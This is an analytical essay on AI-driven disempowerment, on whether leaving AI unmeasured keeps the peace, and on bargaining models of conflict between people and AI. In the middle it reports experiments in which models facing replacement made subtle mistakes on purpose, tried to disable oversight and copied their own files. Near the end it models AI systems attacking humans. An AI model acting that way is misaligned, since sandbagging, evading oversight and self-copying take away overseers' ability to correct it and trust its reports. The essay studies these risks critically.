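Much of ordinary people's power comes from others needing their work, rather than from reserved rights or triggers. Employers pay wages because they need the work, and strikes succeed because stopping work is expensive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for human work has done more than votes to keep societies roughly in line with human interests, and that AI could remove it even if no machine rebels and no one changes the constitution.

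Suppose dockworkers handle all the cargo at a port, a strike costs the port $10 million a day, and the port can afford to lose $50 million. The workers can win within five days. If the port then automates four fifths of the work, a strike costs $2 million a day and the port can hold out for 25 days. The workers still have the right to strike, but they have lost most of their bargaining power. The port owner needs to know only the price of the machines and the wage bill to decide whether to automate, so an official refusal to measure AI would not slow the change.

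Governments could also come to depend less on their citizens. Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states' need for citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials pushed them to extend education and political rights. They compare a future state that lives on taxes from AI companies to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, so a government that mistreats the population they come from risks losing their support. Automated forces would remove that check, and AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew.

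Kulveit and colleagues think that replacing lost wages through redistribution would weaken voters' control of the state. People would depend on state payments, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. This would give the state economic leverage over the voters who are supposed to control it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the changes to reinforce each other, because companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence politics and public opinion.

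People might not notice any of this, because they could be getting richer. If an economy grew from $100 billion to $1,000 billion while the income of workers and other ordinary households doubled from $60 billion to $120 billion, their share would fall from 60% to 12%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme case, people also lose access to necessities, because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

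The formal share would change little in this account. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, described how that could look. Elections continue, but small groups in the parties choose the candidates, using AI systems that technology companies run. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over the size of state payments, and voters are content because they are becoming richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but catastrophic possibility in which the formal institutions suffer as well. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, argues that once wealthy people no longer need workers, they will have reason to unwind reforms such as public education and no reason to support a universal basic income.

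The measurements that would help here differ from those that set off legal triggers. Besides AI's share of output, Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to track what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex legislation becomes, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. They hope these figures would give early warning. But a country that limited AI in response could fall behind others that did not, so they regard limits mostly as stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

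### Objections to the argument

One of Qureshi's objections to Hadshar was that people who had campaigned for decades to win political rights would not let anyone roll them back. Hadshar agreed that she did not expect the United States to take away the vote, which is why her scenario leaves elections in place. That answers the objection as Qureshi put it, but it makes Hadshar's argument harder to test. If formal institutions can all survive while losing their influence, their survival is not evidence for or against it.

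Hadshar acknowledges a stronger objection: almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including some of today's elites and staff at companies that are not in the lead, and that many people ought to be able to organise against it. She replies that AI may make it harder for them to understand what is happening, and that few people in comparable situations have suddenly shown good sense. She also concedes that AI tools could help large numbers of people coordinate faster than ever. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

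Qureshi also pointed out that regimes such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union eventually fell. Hadshar answered that rivals defeated the first and outcompeted the second, and that a single world power would have no rivals. This part of the case is speculative, since it requires both extreme concentration and no outside competitor.

Economists have a more basic doubt, because new technology has displaced particular kinds of work many times, yet American workers have kept roughly the same share of income. Carvalho discusses *Power and Progress*, in which Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson expected AI to lower wages for many people without creating mass joblessness. Carvalho thinks AI differs from earlier machines because it automates thinking, leaving fewer better jobs for displaced workers to move into. He also suspects that people who compete with AI will invest less in learning, which would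 make them easier to replace. Both points depend on AI continuing to improve. Hadshar, interviewed at the end of 2025, says she would worry only about moderate concentration of power if AI stayed at its level then.

The link between being needed and having power is also weaker than the argument requires. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies work hard to please them because they vote. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a democracy, even though its government could draw on the revenue. Neither case is conclusive, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway still needed its people's labour and taxes. But Norway had had universal suffrage since 1913, which suggests that it matters whether strong institutions exist before the new income arrives.

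## Whether leaving AI unmeasured would keep the peace

Declining to measure AI would do little for wages, taxes or bargaining power, because employers and companies already act on their own figures, but it might prevent a conflict. Defenders of Lebanon's avoidance of a census say that a count would reopen a settlement nobody knows how to replace, and someone could make a similar argument about AI. People hold nearly all formal authority, while AI systems, or the people who own them, grow stronger. An official measure of this shift would encourage the growing side to demand more and frighten the other side into resisting. Without one, both might keep to the old division of authority while institutions adapted.

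The argument that leaving AI unmeasured would keep the peace depends on four claims: that a public number gives rivals something to rally around, that no other number would take its place, that both sides would rather not know, and that the gap between formal shares and actual strength grows slowly enough for somebody to manage it.

### A number to rally around

Many people can privately think a division of power is out of date and still do nothing, because nobody wants to protest alone. An official figure changes that because everyone sees it and knows that others have seen it, so a politician can campaign on it. If a statistics agency announced that AI accounted for 30% of production, AI companies might ask for a larger say in writing the rules, and unions might demand strict limits on automation.

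In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer gave another reason to be wary of public information: it can destroy insurance. Suppose a wet summer ruins the crop of a farmer in a valley, a dry summer ruins the crop of a farmer on a hillside, and the two are equally likely. Whichever farmer has a crop will harvest 100 sacks. In spring they agree to split the harvest, which guarantees each of them 50. But if a perfect forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer who will have a crop will refuse, and the other will get nothing. The forecast adds no grain, and beforehand both farmers would have voted against publishing it.

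AI figures are only partly like that forecast. The farmers agree to share because neither knows who will be lucky. With AI, most people expect the same side to grow and disagree mainly about how fast, so that side has much less reason to agree to share. The farmers also have to count the sacks in autumn to carry out their bargain. Under the Windfall Clause, companies would likewise sign before knowing which of them would make enormous profits, then pay according to their measured profits. Hirshleifer's result is a good reason to reach agreements early, but those agreements may need measurements later.

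### Numbers that would appear anyway

If governments declined to measure AI, the public would still have figures. METR and Epoch AI could keep publishing theirs, and Korinek and McKelvey have shown that outsiders can estimate the size of the AI economy from electricity use and chip prices. A defender of the policy could reply that these unofficial figures would be as harmless as private population estimates in Lebanon, which never forced politicians to reallocate a seat.

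But estimates of AI differ far more than estimates of Lebanon's population. The same study can support claims that AI makes up 0.8% of the American economy and that its output grew by 2,271% in a year. Without an official figure, each side can choose the estimate that suits its demands, and with such different numbers they will struggle to agree on a fair division.

Ignorance would also be uneven, because developers would still have their own test results and usage records. AI systems might even have information about themselves that their developers lacked. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) describes experiments in which researchers led AI models to believe that systems with different goals would replace them. Some models deliberately made subtle mistakes, tried to disable their oversight mechanisms, or copied what they took to be their own files to another server.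 The researchers designed these situations to see whether such behaviour was possible, so the results do not show how often it happens in ordinary use. But they show a limit of official testing, which cannot reveal an ability that a system chooses not to use.

### Preferring not to know

People sometimes have good reasons to avoid information. The economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti showed in 2000 that someone who expects to give in to temptation may turn down free information. For example, a woman may avoid cigarettes because she overestimates the danger of smoking. If she suspects the true risk is lower, and that knowing it would lead her to smoke more than she now thinks wise, she does better not to look it up.

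A government might want people to go on making important decisions, but fear that a later government, shown proof that AI systems decide faster at a tenth of the cost, would hand those decisions to them to save money.

However, whether ignorance encourages restraint depends on what people assume when they don't know. The smoker's ignorance protects her only because she assumes the worst. A government without reliable figures may instead believe the advertising and buy more AI than it would have with better information.

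The parties may not agree to leave AI unmeasured either. Maronite leaders feared a census because they expected to lose by it, but Muslim leaders kept asking for a new division of power. AI companies publish good test results to attract customers and investors, but may prefer vagueness where a result would trigger a restriction. Workers and voters have more to lose if AI goes unmeasured, since they need evidence to argue that a restriction is due.

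### How quickly a frozen share becomes worth breaking

The claim that the gap will grow slowly matters most, as a hypothetical example shows. An agreement fixes the rising side's share of everything there is to divide at 10 points out of 100, and the older side's at 90. Either side can break the agreement and force a contest, such as a political campaign, a legal battle or a war. The winner takes all 100 points for good, but each side loses 20 points in the contest, whoever wins.

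If the rising side has a 25% chance of winning, it can expect 25 points minus the 20 it loses, which leaves 5, so it does better to keep its 10. At 30% it can expect exactly 10, and above 30% it gains by breaking the agreement.

Now suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, so a side one ninth as strong as its rival wins 10% of the time. For the rising side to reach a 30% chance, its strength relative to the older side must grow almost fourfold, which takes about 1.95 doublings. The agreement is therefore safe for about 78 years if relative strength doubles every 40 years, but only about two years if it doubles every year. The table assumes yearly doubling.

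| Years since the agreement | Rising side's chance of winning | What the rising side can expect from a contest | What the older side can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −10 | 70 |
| 1 | 18% | −2 | 62 |
| 2 | 31% | 11 | 49 |
| 3 | 47% | 27 | 33 |
| 4 | 64% | 44 | 16 |
| 5 | 78% | 58 | 2 |

Births and emigration changed Lebanon's population at roughly the slower speed, and the old ratio still ended in war. Nobody has measured the relative strength of people and AI, but related quantities have changed much faster than populations do. American spending on AI computing more than doubled in 2025, and METR's time horizon grew about sixtyfold between models released in March 2023 and August 2025. AI's relative strength in a contest with people probably grows more slowly than either, because it also depends on law, public trust and control of buildings and weapons, and because people can use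 AI too. If it doubled every five years, the agreement in the example would last about ten years.

The lack of official measurements does not change any of these dates. The rising side's incentive to break the agreement depends on its actual chance of winning, as long as it knows roughly what that chance is.

### Why two sides fight over something they could divide

A contest in the third year would leave the two sides with 60 points between them instead of 100, so both would do better under any division that gave the rising side more than 27 and the older side more than 33. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* begins with this puzzle, that wars are costly yet keep happening.

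Fearon offered three explanations for war. The sides may have private information about their strength and an incentive to misrepresent it. They may be unable to commit themselves to a deal. Or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible prizes are a form of commitment problem. If two sides cannot share a presidency, they could draw lots for it, with the same odds as a war but without the destruction. But the loser may not accept the result. That leaves private information and the inability to commit as the two basic explanations.

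Leaving AI unmeasured makes misjudgement more likely. Suppose that, a little over two years into the agreement, the rising side's true chance of winning is 35%, but the older side has no reliable figures and believes it is 15%, about what it was eight months after the agreement began. The rising side can expect 15 points from a contest and asks to raise its share from 10% to 20%. The older side thinks the rising side would lose 5 points in a contest, so the demand looks like a bluff. It refuses, and the rising side breaks the agreement. The older side then ends up with 45 points on average, when it could have kept 80 by agreeing.

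The rising side cannot prove its strength by insisting on it, because a weak side would say the same. The older side needs evidence from somebody with no stake in the answer. An official testing centre could supply some of it, though a capability score would not measure money, allies or public support.

Misjudgement is a better explanation of how fights start than of why they last. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's abilities and resolve quite accurately. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Something besides bad information must have kept these long wars going.

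### The promise that a growing side cannot keep

A *commitment problem* arises when a deal fails because a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand more later. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the political science blog Political Violence at a Glance, describes a rising state that would like to guarantee it will not exploit its future strength and a declining state that would like to accept. Both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, so the declining state may attack while it still can.

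Powell gives an exact condition for this. Bargaining breaks down if, at some time t,

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁(t) is what the rising side could secure by force at time t, and M₂(t) is what the older side could secure. B is the value of everything to be divided, now and in the future. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight both sides give to the next period compared with this one. The left-hand side of the formula measures how much the rising side's power grows in one period. The right-hand side is the *bargaining surplus*, which is what would remain if each side received only what it could take by force. The two sides fight when the growth in power is larger than the surplus.

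The invented example meets this condition if strength doubles every year, one period lasts seven years, and each year counts 5% less than the one before, which makes δ about 0.70. After seven years the rising side has a 93% chance of winning and could secure about 73 points a year by force, while a contest today would bring it −10. The growth in its power is therefore 0.70 × 73 + 10, or about 61. The older side could secure 70 today, so the surplus is 100 − (70 − 10), or 40, which is less than the growth in the rising side's power.

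The rising side could try to keep the peace by giving the older side everything for seven years. After that it could take 73 points a year by force, so nobody would believe a promise to accept less, and the older side could count on at most 27. Including the first seven years, the offer is worth the equivalent of about 49 points a year to the older side, while forcing a contest at once is worth 70.

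If strength doubles only every 40 years, then for the first 47 years the rising side would expect to lose more than it won from a contest. The older side gives little weight to losses that far off, so it has no reason to attack. Powell also considers a single, permanent jump in power. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything and both sides are very patient, the declining side attacks only if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

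### The best reply for silence

Measurement can correct a misjudgement without making a promise credible. In the example, an accurate forecast that strength will double every year would persuade the older side to attack, whereas it would keep the peace if it believed that strength doubled every 40 years. Defenders of not measuring can therefore say that critics have considered the danger of misjudgement but not the danger of promises that aren't credible.

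Powell's discussion of Britain in the 1930s gives some support to the idea that uncertainty can keep the peace. British officials were unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions they hoped would satisfy him. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, they became more confident about his aims and less willing to compromise. Better information brought war closer because they learned that they faced an opponent they would rather fight than accommodate.

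News of decline is especially dangerous when striking first brings an advantage. Powell shows that a state that keeps negotiating then in effect suffers a sudden loss of power, because it gives the other side the chance to strike. The expense of staying on guard can also make an attack tempting. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A government that had to spend more each year on monitoring AI systems could begin to reason the same way. Barnett describes a pre-emptive move involving AI, in which states that expect a global ban on advanced AI development might stockpile chips before it takes effect.

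But silence can prevent such an attack only if the older side doesn't know it is declining. Keeping AI figures secret would not stop people from expecting AI to improve, and suspicion can be enough to start a fight. The Political Violence at a Glance post introduces work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argued in 2014 that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment that a state chooses to make. Rivals who can see the investment can deter it by threatening to attack. If they can't see it, a state may try to finish a new weapon in secret, and its rivals may attack without good evidence that the weapon exists. Debs and Monteiro apply this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which officials justified by weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

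Training an AI model is closer to a secret weapons programme than to a rising birth rate, because a company decides to do it and outsiders may not find out. Governments that had no figures and followed Barnett's advice to act early might restrict harmless AI along with dangerous AI. Similarly, in Debs and Monteiro's model, the more effective a preventive attack is, the more often it falls on states that were not arming.

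Even where ignorance delays a fight, it may not preserve the older side's share. In the example, the rising side could wait two years and then ask for a little more each year, always slightly more than it could win by fighting. An older side that checked each demand separately might keep agreeing. By the fifth year it would have given up more than half of its original 90 points without a fight, and the arrangement that not measuring AI was meant to protect would be gone.

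### If the rising side is AI systems with aims of their own

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, apply bargaining theory to AI systems that have goals at least partly different from human ones, can anticipate what people will do, and are neither easy to control nor strong enough to win a conflict without losses. Under current law such a system is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would support the owner. Threatening to punish the system therefore achieves little, because it already expects to lose everything.

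In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and AI systems each choose whether to attack the other side, by trying to disable it permanently, or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each receives 3,000. If both attack, each receives 1,000. If only one attacks, it receives 5,000 and the other receives nothing. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does (5,000 instead of 3,000, or 1,000 instead of nothing), so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. The numbers are assumptions. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, and that treating all humans as one player and all AI systems as another is a simplification.

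They then test whether giving AI systems basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, would help. With the original numbers it can. People make the systems work for them and receive 3,500, while the systems obey and receive 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. But if a successful lone attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the protections works. People would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the systems obedient, and would end up with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the systems alone. A promise of protection is also hard to believe, because people who expect AI to become stronger have a reason to crush it now, and the systems can work that out.

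The commitment problem is therefore severe with AI too. No court has authority over both sides, and software can suddenly become more powerful when its copies gain access to more chips. While a system is still weak, people can also attack it with unusually little loss by switching it off. Such an attack destroys little of what the sides could otherwise share, so they gain less by bargaining instead.

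Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. A system might provide a medical treatment in return for computing power, and a long series of such trades could be worth more than anything either side could seize. Each side would then want to do whatever it expected the other to do, so peace and mutual attack would both be stable. A public law giving AI systems these rights would help by signalling that people intended to cooperate.

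Legal recognition would fail to keep the peace with AI systems that could win a conflict with trivial losses and do without human labour. It might also give AI systems the wealth to become that strong. Salib and Goldstein answer that peace depends on whether trade is worth more than conflict, even if the systems could win. They would withdraw legal recognition from systems that used their resources to become more dangerous to people.

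Salib and Goldstein's plan depends on people knowing how capable AI systems are. They would deny AI systems a general right to privacy, because hidden abilities make it harder for humans and AI systems to agree on how a fight would end. They would also deny them rights to improve or copy themselves, since a sudden gain in strength could make earlier promises worthless. A government that refused to test AI would give it much of the concealment that Salib and Goldstein want to prevent.

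### If the rising side is the people who own AI

AI that does exactly what its owners want would not remove the conflict. Salib and Goldstein note that two hostile groups of people would still be hostile if each had an obedient AI system. The conflict would then be between owners and everyone else, or between governments.

Within a country, a court can enforce a contract or a tax bill against a company, so a promise to share future profits is far more credible than a promise between enemies at war. Powell draws a comparison with binding arbitration, which both parties to a dispute may prefer to an expensive trial as long as the loser has to accept the result. The law can hold AI owners to their promises only while the state is stronger than their companies. If owners became influential enough to rewrite the tax law, the commitment problem would return.

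Owners can also contest an agreement by lobbying, going to court or moving their business abroad, and they would lose less this way than in a war. If a contest set the rising side back only 5 points instead of 20, that side would gain from breaking the agreement as soon as its chance of winning passed 15%. In the example with yearly doubling, that happens after eight months. Owners could repeatedly reopen the division of income and authority without ever going to war.

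Powell also describes how rivalry inside a country can lead to war between governments. Suppose the ruling faction keeps 80% of the state's resources and gives the opposition 20%. If it settles a dispute with another country, it has a 50% chance of staying in power. If it fights and wins, that chance rises to 90%. Its country has a 70% chance of winning, but the war would destroy a fifth of everything. The faction would need about 83% of what the countries are disputing to do as well from a settlement as from fighting, but the other country would rather fight than let it have more than 76%. No deal satisfies both, even though the faction's country as a whole would gain from a settlement. Leaders who expected victory to give them control of AI systems useful for staying in office would have a similar motive to fight. Better public statistics on AI would not remove that motive, although they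 might help citizens recognise it.

### Measuring openly and fixing shares by law

A government that wants to protect human arrangements can measure AI without basing entitlements on the results, much as India kept taking censuses after it froze each state's share of seats in parliament. The law could reserve votes and public office for people and guarantee them a share of income, whatever the figures showed. New figures alone would then change nobody's entitlement, and both sides would have a better idea of their strength. That would make it easier to tell whether the rising side was bluffing or making a justified demand.

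A legal share does not become safer just because everyone can see the numbers. The law can help by raising the cost of breaking the agreement, for example by letting the state seize the assets of a company that evades its obligations. If the rising side's cost in the example doubled from 20 points to 40, it would need a 50% chance of winning before a contest was worthwhile. This gives a useful margin if change is slow. With strength doubling every 40 years, the agreement would last about 127 years instead of 78, but with yearly doubling it would last only about three years instead of two.

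### Renegotiating on a schedule

The two sides could instead agree in advance to revisit the division at fixed intervals. A 1929 American law set up something similar for seats in the House of Representatives, which now move between states almost automatically after each census. With a schedule, the side that is losing out knows when it will get a hearing, and no politician has to decide when to reopen the subject. This requires an agreed measurement, so it cannot work if officials decline to measure.

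Renegotiation would also change the arrangements that declining to measure AI is supposed to preserve. To keep the rising side from fighting in the yearly example, each new agreement would have to give it more than it could expect to win, or at least 11 points in the second year, 27 in the third and 58 in the fifth. The older side would fall from 90 points to 42 in five years. If it foresaw this, it would still prefer to force a contest at the start, when it could expect 70.

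Fixed dates therefore suit gradual change better than rapid change, which the sides could try to slow. Barnett's plan would do this by limiting the computing power developers may use for training, and would require each government to check that the others complied. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mutual distrust. Governments could use satellite images and electricity records to monitor some of the sites that another government refused to open.

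What the sides renegotiate also matters. Powell considers bargaining over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, where giving ground now makes the next demand harder to refuse. Small concessions need not cause a war, but one that suddenly makes the other side much stronger can. A schedule could vary how much of their income AI companies keep each year while leaving control of the police, the courts and the chip supply out of the bargain. That separation would be hard to enforce, because a company can use its income to gain influence over all three.
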